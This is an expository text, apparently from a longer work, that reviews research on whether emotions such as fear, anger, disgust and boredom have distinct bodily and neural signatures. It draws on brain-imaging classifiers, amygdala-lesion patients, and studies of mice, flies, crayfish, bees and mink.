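A signature might still exist in the combination of measures. Siegel and colleagues trained a program to recognise emotions from several measures at once, and it was right 31.5 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent for random guessing among the five emotions and a neutral state. However, nearly two-fifths of the pooled results concerned anger, so a program that always answered "anger" might have done about as well as the trained one.

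This test was not very sensitive. Few studies measured everything, so the researchers had to estimate more than half of the values. Each case was also a group average, which could have hidden a pattern that was clear within individuals.

Another explanation for the poor results, from the psychologist Robert Levenson, is that laboratory emotions are too weak. A photograph of a snake may not frighten anyone enough to start a fear program. If so, signatures should be clearer in everyday life. *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience* (2020) describes a study that recorded people's physiology as they went about their days and asked them to name what they felt. The recordings still varied considerably between people and between occasions, even when people used the same word.

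### Drawing emotions on the body

The patterns are much clearer when people report where they feel an emotion. Lauri Nummenmaa and colleagues developed a method in which participants colour the parts of a body outline where they feel more or less activity. According to *Happiness feels light and sadness feels heavy*, the maps differ between emotions but look much the same across cultures, and they are similar whether words or films evoke the emotion. *Listen to your inner body* reports that people place fear mainly in the chest and abdomen, anger in the head and arms, and happiness across most of the body.

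These maps mostly cover the same parts of the body but emphasise them differently. In *Mapping the emotional homunculus with fMRI* (2024), people coloured some of the face, hands, trunk and feet for every emotion, except that they did not reliably colour the feet for sadness or anger.

The drawings may be tidier than the recordings partly because people are drawing what they know about an emotion. Many languages have expressions like "butterflies in one's stomach", and someone who knows the expression could colour the stomach without checking what she feels there. People may also feel changes that researchers rarely measure, perhaps in the gut, whose activity is very difficult to record in a laboratory. The maps are good evidence that people in different cultures associate similar sensations with an emotion, but much weaker evidence that their bodies respond in the same way.

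### Brain regions

Early brain-imaging research seemed to find a distinct brain region for each emotion. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* describes an analysis of 106 studies that linked fear to the amygdala, disgust to the insula and globus pallidus, and anger to part of the cortex above the eyes.

In 2012, Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and others published a larger analysis with conflicting results. They compared studies of anger, disgust, fear, happiness and sadness from 1990 to 2007. According to *The embodied brain*, every region active for one emotion was also active for at least one other. Six networks of regions were consistently active across the studies, but none was specific to one emotion.

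The two results can be reconciled, because the amygdala could be active more often in fear than in sadness without being active only in fear. *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015) goes further, describing the amygdala and insula as involved in fear and disgust but neither necessary nor sufficient for experiencing them.

Lindquist's analysis rules out large regions reserved for one emotion, but not small circuits. The smallest unit in a typical brain scan contains hundreds of thousands of neurons. If cells for fear and cells for rage were mixed in the same few cubic millimetres, as they could be in the structures below the cortex that Panksepp studied, a scan would show the same active spot for both.

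### What a classifier learns

Researchers can train a pattern classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples, to recognise an emotion from activity across many brain regions rather than in just one. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* (2013) tested a classifier on nine emotions. For each new scan, the program ranked the nine from most to least likely. After training on other scans of the same person, it ranked the correct emotion between second and third on average, compared with fifth for guessing.

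Later classifiers also work on people whose data they were not trained on. *Cerebral topographies of perceived and felt emotions* (2025), from Heini Saarimäki's group, found emotion patterns that carried over between sets of film clips and between viewers. This is better evidence for shared patterns, because the clips had no sights or sounds in common. But the patterns carried over best between clips in parts of the cortex that are also active when people process social information, and Tomkins and Panksepp would have looked elsewhere for an inherited program. *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed* (2020) reports similar success with dozens of emotions. The regions overlapped, but each emotion had its own combination of them, which was consistent across people.

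Researchers often treat this kind of success as evidence that each emotion has a signature. Philip Kragel and Kevin LaBar did so in 2013, after a classifier learned to distinguish emotions by people's bodily responses to music and films. Another team's classifier had also done this in 2010 with the same music and films, but according to Siegel and colleagues, the two classifiers had learned different patterns.

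A classifier can succeed even if no instance of an emotion looks like the pattern it has learned. Suppose we measure six patches of brain. Each episode of anger activates one of the first three, and each episode of fear activates one of the last three:

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Patch 5 | Patch 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger at a thief | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anger at a friend | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
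| Anger at a referee | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average anger | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average fear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The classifier assigns each new episode to the nearest average. For anger at a referee, the squared distance is 6 from average anger and 12 from average fear, so it correctly labels the episode "anger". It will label every episode correctly, even though no episode has the average pattern and anger at a thief shares no active patch with anger at a friend. Barrett and two colleagues have made the same point with a simulation of brain-imaging studies.

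The labels also affect what these studies find. *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization* explains that researchers usually start with categories such as anger and fear, choose films or stories that separate them as clearly as possible, and then train a program to distinguish them. A harder test is to remove the labels and see whether the data fall into the same groups. When Siegel and colleagues did this with their bodily data, the overlap between the program's groups and the emotions was about 0.07, where 1 is a perfect match.

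*Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* (2022) had more success. It identified recurring bodily states without using the emotion labels, and these states were more common during some emotional clips than others. But everyone saw the clips in the same order, so the states may have varied with the order of the clips as well as the emotions.

### Heights, spiders and police officers

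Another way to check whether instances of an emotion share a pattern is to train a classifier on some kinds of the emotion and test it on another. In the six-patch example, a classifier trained only on anger at thieves and friends and on two kinds of fear could do no better than chance on anger at a referee, because its training data would include no examples involving patch 3.

Wang, Kragel and Satpute (2024), in *Neural Predictors of Fear Depend on the Situation*, did much the same with real fears. They scanned 21 people who watched clips of about 20 seconds showing heights, spiders or social encounters and rated their fear after each one. The researchers then searched the brain patch by patch for activity that predicted the ratings. Most patches that predicted fear did so only in particular situations. For example, a patch that predicted how much someone feared a cliff usually didn't predict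 how much she feared a spider. But with only 21 people, the study could have missed weaker patterns that hold across situations.

The same kinds of clip gave a similar result for the body. McVeigh, Kleckner and colleagues (2024), in *Fear-Related Psychophysiological Patterns Are Situation and Individual Dependent*, showed students 36 first-person videos. In a frightening one, the viewer walks along the edge of a cliff or faces three police officers who are questioning her. In a mild one, she walks down some stairs or along a city street. The researchers had usable sweat recordings from 95 students and heart recordings from 93, and tried to predict each fear rating from the bodily response:

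predicted fear = *β* × bodily response + *b*

If fear has one bodily signature, the same *β* and *b* should fit everyone and every kind of fear reasonably well. The researchers compared this model with others that let the two numbers vary by person, situation or both. The best model by far used different numbers for heights, spiders and social threats, and also let people differ within each situation. *Subjective and psychophysiological response to pictures of ancestral and modern threats* (2026) found something similar. People who reported more fear of heights also had stronger skin responses to pictures of them, but the study did not find this relationship for venomous snakes.

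This is stronger evidence for constructionism than the pooled studies are. Poor equipment or weak emotions could also make the results of 202 studies disagree, but they would not make fear of heights differ consistently from fear of spiders.

There is good evidence on the other side, however. Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *A distributed fMRI-based signature for the subjective experience of fear*, used scans of 67 people to build a whole-brain pattern that also predicted how afraid people felt in two new groups. *Oxytocin Reduces Subjective Fear in Naturalistic Social Contexts* (2025) describes a newer pattern that also accounts for how regions vary together. Given two scans, this pattern identified the one recorded during fear 97 percent of the time for social clips and every time for other clips. So a pattern across the whole brain can carry over between situations even if most small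 patches, taken separately, do not.

Such a pattern may not be specific to fear, though. It distinguishes fear from no fear, but a pattern that tracked any unpleasant arousal could do the same. *Are you afraid?* (2026) found some bodily and brain responses common to several frightening scenes and others peculiar to each. It has the same limitation, because it compared the scenes with a resting baseline rather than with another emotion. The pattern could also be tracking what is on the screen. *Interaction between the prefrontal and visual cortices supports subjective fear* (Taschereau-Dumouchel, Côté and colleagues, 2024) found that visual areas carry fear-predicting patterns whether or not people say they are afraid.

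A brain pattern that works well in one task can mislead in another. *Emotion regulation capacity lacks a shared neural signature* (2026) tested an existing pattern for negative feeling on 730 people. The pattern grew stronger when they saw something upsetting, as expected, but it grew slightly stronger still when they reinterpreted what they saw to feel better.

The best evidence for machinery that most people share comes from a simpler task, in which people learn that a harmless signal predicts something unpleasant. *Neural correlates of human fear conditioning and sources of variability* combined scans of 2,199 people from nine countries and found that this learning consistently engages one network, which helps monitor and control the body's state. But this kind of learning is only one part of fear.

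### Patient S.M.

Scans show which regions are active during an emotion, but not whether the emotion depends on them. Studies of brain damage are better evidence of whether it does. S.M., the woman without an amygdala, has Urbach–Wiethe disease, a rare condition that can destroy the amygdala on both sides while sparing most of the brain. *The Amygdala and Politics* (2026) describes the result as a profound absence of fear, with happiness and anger largely preserved. *(Why) Do You Like Scary Movies?* discusses an attempt by Justin Feinstein and colleagues to frighten S.M. when she was 44. She showed hardly any fear, even of horror films. According to *A review of neuroimaging studies of race-related prejudice*, she could draw happy, sad, angry or disgusted faces, but not a frightened one.

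The findings so far fit affect-program theory, because damage to one structure seems to have removed one emotion and left the others intact. But carbon dioxide makes S.M. and some other patients with amygdala damage panic. *Defensive eye-blink startle responses in a human experimental model of anxiety* notes that people without an amygdala can respond strongly, both emotionally and physically, to air containing 35 percent carbon dioxide. Patients like S.M. may even panic more readily than other people, so *Subregional Shape Alterations in the Amygdala in Patients with Panic Disorder* suggests that a healthy amygdala helps to restrain panic.

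Adolphs concludes that this panic is a different state from fear of outside threats. But fear could also be one state with several triggers, only some of which S.M. has lost. To decide, we would need to compare S.M.'s panic with other people's fear of a snake once each is under way. If both narrowed attention, persisted and changed later choices in the same ways, it would be reasonable to call them one state in the functionalist's sense.

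Findings from other patients weaken the claim that fear of outside threats depends on the amygdala. *Evidence for mirror systems in emotions* notes that about half of reported patients with amygdala damage recognise fear in others normally, and that one expresses a normal range of emotion. Infant primates with similar damage grimaced and screamed more than healthy ones in social encounters. Age at injury may explain some of the differences between patients, as people who lose the amygdala later in life tend to recognise fearful faces normally. *Memory and Self* reports wide variation even among people with Urbach–Wiethe disease.

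### Missing feelings or missing words

S.M. is the best candidate for a person who lacks all or most of a basic emotion. Some people without brain injuries also seem to have much less fear than others. *What can we learn about emotion by studying psychopathy?* lists several ways in which psychopathy resembles amygdala damage. People with psychopathic traits report less fear, sweat less when they expect something unpleasant, and are worse at recognising fear in faces and voices. Psychopathy is a matter of degree, so it suggests that fear can be weak, but not that some healthy people have none.

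In the early 1970s, the psychiatrist Peter Sifneos coined the term "alexithymia", from the Greek for "no words for feelings", for patients who had trouble identifying and describing their emotions. Surveys often find it in about one adult in ten. Someone with alexithymia may know that she feels terrible before an exam but be unable to say whether she is frightened, angry or ill.

The three views explain her condition differently. An affect-program theorist can say that her fear program is running normally but she can't name the result. A constructionist can say that without a well-developed concept of fear, she has only an unpleasant feeling and a churning stomach. A functionalist would look at what the state does. If an exam makes her check her notes and an insult makes her argue, she is probably in two different states, whatever she calls them.

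The usual questionnaires can't settle this because they ask people how well they know their own feelings, and people who know their feelings poorly may also misjudge how well they know them.

A basic emotion is one that every normal member of a species has, so a rare disease that removes fear is not a counterexample to universality, just as people born without an arm are not evidence against humans normally having two. A counterexample would be a healthy population in which most people handled snakes and watched horror films as S.M. did.

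### Why a missing signature hurts one view more than another

If better scanners confirm that fear has no signature, one explanation would be that different situations require different responses. Someone hiding from a burglar needs a different bodily state from someone running away. Another explanation is degeneracy, which Siegel and colleagues define as the capacity of dissimilar mechanisms to perform the same function in the same situation.

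Blood pressure is a simple example. It depends roughly on how much blood the heart pumps and how strongly the vessels resist the flow:

pressure = flow × resistance

Blood pressure is blood flow multiplied by the resistance of the blood vessels, so a person with a flow of 5 and a resistance of 20 has a pressure of 100. Her body can raise it to 120 by increasing the flow to 6 or the resistance to 24. Two frightened people could therefore prepare for the same danger with the same rise in pressure, though only one of them has a pounding heart. Brains may also have more than one way to produce the same result, which could explain why some patients without an amygdala recognise fear and others do not.

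Degeneracy is a problem for Ekman, who expected a signature for each emotion. It is less of a problem for Cosmides and Tooby, whose fear program speeds up the heart for running and slows it down for hiding. Their theory allows the bodily responses to differ completely, as long as the same program selects them. But that program must still exist somewhere in the brain, and it would become hard to believe in if increasingly precise recordings never found anything common to different kinds of fear.

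Degeneracy is much less of a problem for functionalists, because they never required fear to have one mechanism. But it doesn't show that they are right. On their view, different mechanisms count as fear only if they do the same job, and finding two patterns in brain scans cannot establish that they do. Functionalism would be weakened if fear of heights and fear of spiders also had different effects, for example if one made people alert to every kind of danger and the other did not.

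Constructionists expect varied patterns, so the strongest evidence against their view would be a signature that holds across situations and cultures. A classifier trained only on Americans' fear of heights would have to recognise fear of spiders and of angry neighbours among the Hadza, in individual episodes, without classifying anger as fear.

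## Fear, joy and anger in other animals

Researchers can record far more of a mouse's brain than of a person's, but a mouse cannot tell them how it feels. One way around this is to run the same experiment on people and mice and see whether something that changes people's feelings also changes what mice do. Kauvar, Richman and Liu (2025) did this in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, with a device eye doctors use to check eye pressure.

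### Puffs of air in people and mice

The device fires a puff of air that lasts about 60 milliseconds. People blink almost at once and then keep the eye partly closed for a moment. Kauvar and colleagues treated the blink as a reflex and the later closure, from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds after the puff, as a possible sign of emotion.

Four healthy volunteers received ketamine on one visit and salt water on another, without knowing which was which. Ketamine is an anaesthetic that, at low doses, leaves people awake but detached from what is happening to them. On salt water, the volunteers described the puffs with words such as "very unpleasant". On ketamine, they still noticed the puffs and blinked, but kept the eye closed much less afterwards, and one found the puffs "entertaining". The volunteers whose eye closure after the blink fell most also reported the largest change in how the puffs felt.

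Mice responded in the same two stages, and ketamine again reduced only the second. When mice received eight puffs in a row, their eyes closed further over the series and reopened slowly afterwards. They also drank less of a nutritional shake. The state therefore outlasted the puffs, grew with their number and affected an unrelated activity, as an emotion should by Anderson and Adolphs's criteria. If ketamine had removed the later closure in people but not in mice, that would have counted against a shared state.

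The researchers also recorded brain activity in mice and in seven epilepsy patients, whose surgeons had implanted electrodes to locate the source of their seizures. Stanford's *Study reveals how sensory experiences trigger lasting emotions* describes a strong, brief burst across the brain about 200 milliseconds after the puff, then slower activity in a smaller set of circuits for roughly another 700 milliseconds. In both species, ketamine left the overall burst largely unchanged but shortened the slower activity.

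In the mice, the researchers could account for ketamine's effect by changing one number, the time constant τ, which determines how quickly the activity fades:

activity after *t* seconds = starting activity × e^(−*t*/τ)

Suppose each puff adds 1 to the activity and the puffs come 3 seconds apart. If τ is 10 seconds, 74 percent of the activity remains when the next puff arrives, and the eighth puff brings the total to about 3.5. If τ is 1 second, only 5 percent remains, and the eighth puff brings the total to about 1.05. With the shorter τ, the state barely builds up, although each puff has the same immediate effect. These values of τ are invented, and the real model also has an upper limit.

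This is good evidence that people and mice, whose last common ancestor lived some 70 million years ago, turn brief unpleasant events into a lasting negative state in a similar way. But the researchers chose the seven patients from a group of 14 because their later eye closure decreased under ketamine and recovered afterwards, so the recordings cannot show how common the effect is. Ketamine also shortened the mice's lasting response to a neutral tone, so it probably makes many kinds of brain activity fade faster, whether or not they are related to emotion.

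It is also unclear which emotion the puffs produced, if any. Someone who calls a puff "annoying" might be slightly angry, and someone waiting for the next puff might be slightly afraid. In The Transmitter's *Eye puffs prompt separable sensory, affective brain responses in mice, people*, Adolphs doubts that the state is an emotion and suggests testing whether unpleasant pictures, sounds or smells produce the same brain activity. Karl Deisseroth, who led the study, replies that the participants described an emotional response.

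If Adolphs's test succeeded, it would strengthen the case that mice and humans share an unpleasant state, but it would not show that mice share our fear. That would require a threat and, say, a foul taste to leave different lasting patterns, with the same difference in both species.

### The faces of mice

In *Facial expressions of emotion states and their neuronal correlates in mice* (2020), Dolensek, Gehrlach and colleagues compared several unpleasant events in the same animals. They filmed the mice tasting sugar or bitter quinine, receiving a shock to the tail, falling ill after an injection of lithium chloride, freezing, or trying to escape. Untrained people could see the faces move but could not tell what had happened to the mouse. A computer program identified every kind of event with more than 90 percent accuracy, compared with about 14 percent for guessing.

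The researchers assumed that a mouse tasting quinine was disgusted and that one tasting sugar felt pleasure. The program's success alone doesn't support these labels, because each face might be a reflex to a particular taste. But weak salt water, which mice like, produced the sugar face, while strong salt water produced the quinine face. Thirsty mice showed more of the sugar face than mice that had drunk their fill. And mice that had been made ill with lithium chloride after drinking sugar water showed the quinine face when they tasted sugar again.

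The faces therefore depended on what a taste meant to the mouse as well as the taste itself. As further evidence, mice made the quinine face without tasting quinine when the researchers used light to activate neurons at the back of the insula.

Valence cannot fully explain these results, because quinine, illness and a shock are all unpleasant but produced different faces. The study is therefore some of the best evidence that mice have states more specific than feeling good or bad, and the state behind the quinine face is plausibly related to human disgust. Newborn babies also gape at bitter tastes, as van Heijst and colleagues note. Disgust at a corpse or a betrayal goes beyond rejecting a bitter drink, and the experiment does not test for it.

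The results for fear were less clear, because the face of a mouse trying to escape resembled the faces of mice in pain or tasting something bitter. The results for joy were little clearer. The Max Planck Institute of Psychiatry's *The facial expressions of mice* calls the thirsty mice's expression "joyful", but the paper itself refers only to pleasure, and one can enjoy a drink without feeling joy.

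### Flies under a shadow and crayfish in a maze

Flies have no such facial expressions, so researchers look at how long a threat affects them. In a Caltech experiment reported in *Behavioral Responses to a Repetitive Visual Threat Stimulus Express a Persistent State* (2015), Gibson, Anderson and others repeatedly passed a shadow over fruit flies. The flies moved faster, hopped more and occasionally froze. Flies that had been feeding left their food, and the more shadows they had seen, the longer they took to come back.

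A simple reflex would have ended when the shadow passed. The flies' behaviour fits a leaky integrator, a quantity that rises with each shadow and drains away between them. The mouse model works in much the same way, but so does the robot vacuum cleaner's "danger" number, which makes the flies' lasting state weak evidence of fear. Nematode worms, which have only about 300 neurons, also pass part of the test. *Electric shock causes a fleeing-like persistent behavioral response* reports that they keep fleeing after a shock and ignore food. Gibson acknowledges in Caltech's *Do fruit flies have emotions* that such work cannot show whether flies have feelings.

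In *Anxiety-like behavior in crayfish is controlled by serotonin*, Fossat, Bacque-Cazenave and colleagues (2014) put crayfish in an underwater maze with two dark arms and two lit ones. Unstressed crayfish preferred the dark but explored the whole maze, spending 43 percent of their time in the dark arms and 36 percent in the lit ones. After half an hour of exposure to intermittent electric fields, crayfish either rarely entered the lit arms or soon left them. The effect lasted at least 30 minutes and was gone within 90.

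The stressed animals had more serotonin in their brains, and injecting serotonin into unstressed crayfish made them avoid the light too. Chlordiazepoxide, a drug that reduces anxiety in people, restored exploration in both the stressed and the injected crayfish. Fossat and colleagues found that the drug had no significant effect on how unstressed crayfish moved, so it had not simply made the animals more active.

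A drug that treats anxiety in humans also works on crayfish, which suggests that some of the chemistry behind anxiety is very old. But the same chemicals can have different functions in different nervous systems, so the drug's effect doesn't establish that a stressed crayfish feels anxious, or that its state does everything that anxiety does in humans.

### How a judgement-bias test works

Anxious or depressed people tend to interpret ambiguous information negatively. If animals in a bad state do so too, their choices could reveal the valence of the state. Researchers first tried this with rats in 2004 and have since used it in more than 200 studies, according to Mendl (2026), in *Shared feelings?*

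Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward*, tested 48 bumblebees like this:

1. A bee learns that a blue screen means strong sugar water in, say, the left chamber, and that a green screen means weaker sugar water in the right one. The wrong chamber contains plain water. Other bees learn the reverse.
2. Once the bee chooses correctly at least 80 percent of the time, the experimenter shakes it for a minute, traps it under a sponge for three seconds, or leaves it alone.
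3. The bee sees a colour between blue and green, and has to choose a chamber.
4. If it enters the chamber where it used to find strong sugar water, the researchers count the choice as optimistic. If it enters the other, they count it as pessimistic.

The researchers numbered the colours from 1, which meant strong sugar water, to 5, which meant weak. They fitted this curve to the choices, where *C* is the colour and *B* is the point at which a bee is equally likely to choose either chamber:

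P(optimistic choice) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*B* − *C*)/0.56))

| Treatment | *B* | Chance of an optimistic choice at the middle colour |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 3.38 | 66% |
| Shaken | 2.55 | 31% |
| Trapped | 2.68 | 36% |

All three groups responded perfectly to the two colours they had learned, so shaking and trapping had not damaged their memory or colour vision. One weakness is that the experimenter knew which treatment each bee had received.

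Making bees choose between two chambers also avoids a problem with older tests, which often measured how quickly an animal approached an ambiguous signal and took speed as a sign of optimism. Procenko and colleagues found that trapped bees chose faster than untouched ones, so they might have looked optimistic in an older test.

The test can also detect good states. In *Positive affective contagion in bumblebees* (2025), bees that had just received an unexpected drop of sugar water flew to ambiguous flowers sooner than other bees did. They also made more optimistic choices in a maze. Bees that had spent 30 seconds with a rewarded bee were just as quick as the rewarded bees. This did not happen in the dark, so bees probably need to see each other. Mendl points out that a short transparent partition prevented the effect but a longer one did not, perhaps because the longer one kept the bees closer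 together.

These studies are good evidence that bees have lasting states that affect what they expect. They are weaker evidence of joy or fear, since contentment, excitement and relief might all make a bee optimistic. A bee could also expect less without feeling bad, just as a shopper could after learning that the bakery often sells out.

A finer version of the test might separate fear from anger. In 2001, Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported that fearful people judged risks pessimistically while angry people judged them optimistically, although both states are unpleasant. If threatened and provoked animals differed in the same way, that would be much better evidence of particular emotions than pessimism alone.

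### Do these animals feel afraid?

LeDoux uses the word "fear" only for the feeling, and thinks that most of these experiments are about circuits that detect threats and organise defences. He has therefore recommended that researchers say "threat conditioning" instead of "fear conditioning". He told The Transmitter that we cannot attribute a person's experience to a mouse just because the mouse behaves like a person.

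Some evidence from people supports his caution. van Heijst and colleagues describe an experiment in which happy or angry faces appeared for 30 milliseconds before neutral ones hid them. People did not notice the emotional faces, but their own facial muscles responded differently to the two kinds. Mice could likewise make faces without being aware of anything. (The people were unaware of the trigger, though, which is not the same as feeling nothing.)

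The ketamine experiment gives some reason to disagree with LeDoux about mice. In people, the drug reduced both the later eye closure and the unpleasant feeling, so when it reduces the closure in mice, it may well reduce a feeling too. LeDoux can answer that the human feeling depended on parts of the cortex that mice lack, and that the drug affected those parts separately.

Panksepp replied that feelings do not depend on the cortex. He found that rats whose cortex had been removed soon after birth still played with one another. He also pointed out that people report strong feelings when surgeons stimulate deep brain regions like those he had studied in animals. The rats show that organised emotional behaviour can survive without the cortex. The patients' reports are better evidence about feelings, but the patients still had a cortex, which may have turned the effects of the stimulation into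 fear.

Barrett's objection is different. She accepts that animals have affect, so a growling dog may well feel bad and agitated. But she doubts that dogs can form a concept of anger that covers events as different as an insult and a traffic jam. In her view, a dog without that concept isn't angry, even if it looks angry to its owner.

The mouse faces pose a problem for this argument. Quinine, strong salt water and sugar that had earlier been followed by illness taste different, but mice made the same face in response to all three and a different face in response to a shock. Barrett could say that the mice were only rejecting food. Even then, they would have a state that is more specific than unpleasant affect and that groups different things by what they mean for the animal. The remaining disagreement would be largely about whether to call that state an emotion.

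De Waal and the philosopher Kristin Andrews replied to sceptics in *Science* in 2022. They pointed out that doctors long doubted whether babies could feel pain, and that babies, like other animals, cannot describe their pain. This is a good answer to anyone who treats speech as the only evidence of feeling, but it is less effective against Barrett, who would also deny that a newborn has anger.

### Inherited or evolved twice

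Emotional states might have evolved more than once, as wings did in birds and bats, whose last common ancestor had none. That would limit Sober's argument from descent, which supports a shared mechanism only where two animals inherited their similarity from a common ancestor.

Mice and people probably inherited the two-stage response to air puffs from a common ancestor, since their brains have the same general plan. Testing more mammals, such as dogs and bats, would help to confirm this. The case for shared inheritance is much weaker for flies, which are about as distantly related to us as octopuses are. *Animal emotion* suggests that lasting states might evolve repeatedly because they are useful wherever one danger makes another more likely, as when an animal has wandered into an area full of predators. The crayfish may be a mixed case, with inherited chemistry in circuits that evolved separately.

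A functionalist could count a fly's state as fear whether it shares an origin with ours or evolved separately, because a state that evolved twice can still do the same job. A defender of inherited affect programs would count it as fear in our sense only if it came from the same ancestral program. Similarity that evolved separately is also weaker evidence of a shared feeling, because the underlying mechanisms may differ.

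### The missing evidence on anger

Anger is the least studied of the three emotions in this research. Dolensek's team did not try to make their mice angry. Arthropods from crayfish to flies fight, but *Balancing Prediction and Surprise* notes that a sceptic could regard this as an innate response, like moving towards light. *Behavioural and neurogenetic evidence for emotion primitives in the fruit fly Drosophila* (2026) cites a study in which flies that kept winning fights and flies that kept losing them ended up in states of opposite valence, which affected how they explored objects and crossed gaps. These states seem closer to triumph and defeat than to anger.

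A better experiment would start with something that ought to cause anger, such as blocking an animal's way to food it expects. If blocked animals then became less cautious and more likely to attack an unrelated intruder, while threatened animals became more cautious, the species would have two unpleasant states with different effects on behavior. Finding the same contrast in people, dogs and mice would be good evidence that mammals share both fear and anger. If blocking and threatening had the same lasting effects in mice and dogs, the emotional state they share with us might be little more than unpleasant arousal.

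## Boredom and contentment

Most lists of basic emotions omit boredom and contentment, and researchers don't agree on a facial expression for either. Keltner and Cordaro have proposed drooping eyelids and a head resting on one hand for boredom, and a smile with drooping eyelids for contentment. But tired people may also rest their heads on their hands. To find out whether a mink or a machine can be bored, researchers have to look mainly at the effects of boredom.

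### Boredom as an error signal

Trudel, Risko and colleagues (2025), in *Boredom signals deviation from a cognitive homeostatic set point*, compare the mind to a body that keeps its temperature within a certain range. They think people also have a range of mental engagement that suits them, and that boredom is one sign of having left it. Suppose a man in a meeting is comfortable when his engagement is between 4 and 7 on an invented ten-point scale:

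1. **Target.** His brain tries to stay between 4 and 7.
2. **Measurement.** The speaker is reading out a document that he has already read, so his engagement is 2.
3. **Error.** He is 2 points below his range, and he feels bored.
4. **Search.** He looks for something else to occupy him. Planning his holiday raises his engagement to 5, and the boredom stops.

The search may make the man miss a question, and lapses like this could be why bored people do badly on tasks that need steady attention.

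People can become less engaged because a task gives them nothing to work out or because they cannot work it out. Trudel and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played rock, paper, scissors against a computer and either won or lost every round. Those who felt they had a lot of control and those who felt they had very little were among the most bored. In another experiment, people did a task like air traffic control and were most bored when it was very easy or very hard.

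One might object that people usually avoid mental effort. Trudel and colleagues answer that people also build model cathedrals out of toothpicks, and that such work may not feel effortful to someone absorbed in it.

They also think the range can move. If the man spends a year playing fast video games, his range might rise to between 6 and 9, and a meeting that scores 5 would then bore him. This could explain why some people are bored so often. It also makes the theory harder to test, because a defender can explain almost any case of boredom by saying the person's range moved. Researchers don't yet know which measurements would show that someone is outside their range. People usually describe boredom as a state of low arousal, but studies of heart rate and sweating are split almost evenly between finding high arousal and finding low arousal.

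### Electric shocks in an empty room

Wilson and colleagues (2014), in *Just think*, left people alone for 15 minutes with nothing to do but think or press a button that gave them an electric shock. They had all tried the shock once beforehand. Among those who had said they would pay to avoid another, 12 of the 18 men and 6 of the 24 women pressed the button at least once, and one man gave himself 190 shocks.

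Two details of the results weaken this evidence that bored people will seek any stimulation, even pain. Fox and colleagues (2014) point out in *Is thinking really aversive?* that 57 percent of the participants never pressed the shock button and only 17 percent pressed it more than twice. The people who shocked themselves also did not report significantly more boredom than the others.

*Motivations underlying self-infliction of pain during thinking for pleasure* (Eder, Maas and colleagues, 2022) reports four similar experiments with 254 people. The shock was adjusted until each person found it slightly painful. In the first experiment, participants could choose a weaker, familiar, stronger or random shock. Most tried all four, though someone who only wanted a distraction from thinking should have chosen the weakest. In the last experiment, people who shocked themselves did so most often in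 the first few minutes, before they had much time to get bored. Many participants in these studies said they were curious.

Curiosity therefore explains the shocks better than boredom does. *Boredom drives people to seek new experiences* (Dolan, 2025) reports more direct evidence from three other experiments, in which bored people were more likely to choose a new experience, even an unpleasant one.

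Wilson and colleagues had also found that Americans enjoyed activities such as reading much more than sitting and thinking. *Cross-cultural consistency and relativity in the enjoyment of thinking versus doing* (2018) reports the same result in all 11 countries studied, with 2,557 participants. Enjoyment of thinking varied by country, but five personal characteristics, including experience of meditation and use of phones, accounted for the differences. The preference for having something to do is widespread, but it is only indirect evidence about boredom, since someone can prefer a book to her own thoughts without finding her thoughts boring.

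### Mink in bare cages

An animal that lies still in a bare cage might be bored, but it might also be apathetic or depressed. Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, tried to distinguish these states by how much interest a mink takes in different things:

| State | Unpleasant things | Neutral things | Pleasant things |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apathy | Low | Low | Low |
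| Loss of pleasure, as in depression | Normal | Low | Low |
| Boredom | High | High | High |

For seven months, 16 mink lived in bare cages, while 13 others also had access to a larger cage with running water, shelves and toys. Meagher and Mason then presented each mink with up to ten things. Some were unpleasant, such as a puff of air, some were neutral, such as a scented candle, and some were attractive, such as a moving toothbrush, which mink love to chase. The mink from the bare cages touched all three kinds sooner. They also spent longer looking at and touching the things overall, but when the researchers analysed each kind separately, the difference was clear only for the neutral ones.

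Boredom would have been a less likely explanation if the mink from the bare cages had ignored everything, or had shown more interest only in pleasant things. Fear does not explain the result, because the two groups showed about the same number of signs of it. *Boredom-like exploratory responses in farmed mink* (Polanco, Meagher and Mason, 2021) reports that enrichment quickly reduces this interest. *Towards a task to assess boredom-like states in pigs* (Hintze, Heigl and Winckler, 2024) describes a similar result in ferrets, which spent less time touching unpleasant and neutral things when they had regular playtime.

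These studies are good evidence that monotony makes some animals seek almost any kind of stimulation, but weaker evidence that the animals feel bad. The mink with toys had received new objects every month, so a candle may have been less novel to them. A judgement-bias test would help, because a mink in an unpleasant state should expect less from an ambiguous signal.

Time seems to pass slowly for bored people, which suggests another test. *Bored at home?*, a review of research on laboratory rats and mice, suggests teaching animals to expect a reward after a fixed delay, then checking whether monotony changes when they start to anticipate the reward. If bored animals began to look for it too early, that would be a more specific similarity to human boredom than an interest in candles.

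The evidence for rats is less convincing. In *Rat boredom-like behaviour in a monotonous versus a varied foraging task* (Burn, Ng and Parker, 2025), 20 rats dug for food for 20 minutes. In one version of the task, the flavour of the food and the material covering it kept changing, while in the other they stayed the same. By the end, rats in the monotonous version touched the exit box about 3.4 times a minute, compared with 2.3 in the varied version. No other sign of boredom clearly differed, and the three rats that jumped out of the arena were all doing the varied task.

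### Is boredom a modern invention?

Some scholars trace boredom to eighteenth-century Europe, link it to modern life, and think people elsewhere get bored only if they have become Westernised. In *Boredom, time, and modernity*, Musharbash disagrees, drawing on fieldwork in the Aboriginal settlement of Yuendumu in central Australia. Musharbash thinks boredom there arose from the settlement's own history and from local ideas about time and what it is to be a person. Live Science's *Boredom* adds that for the Warlpiri people of Yuendumu, being bored means having too few people around to make life interesting, rather than having nothing to do.

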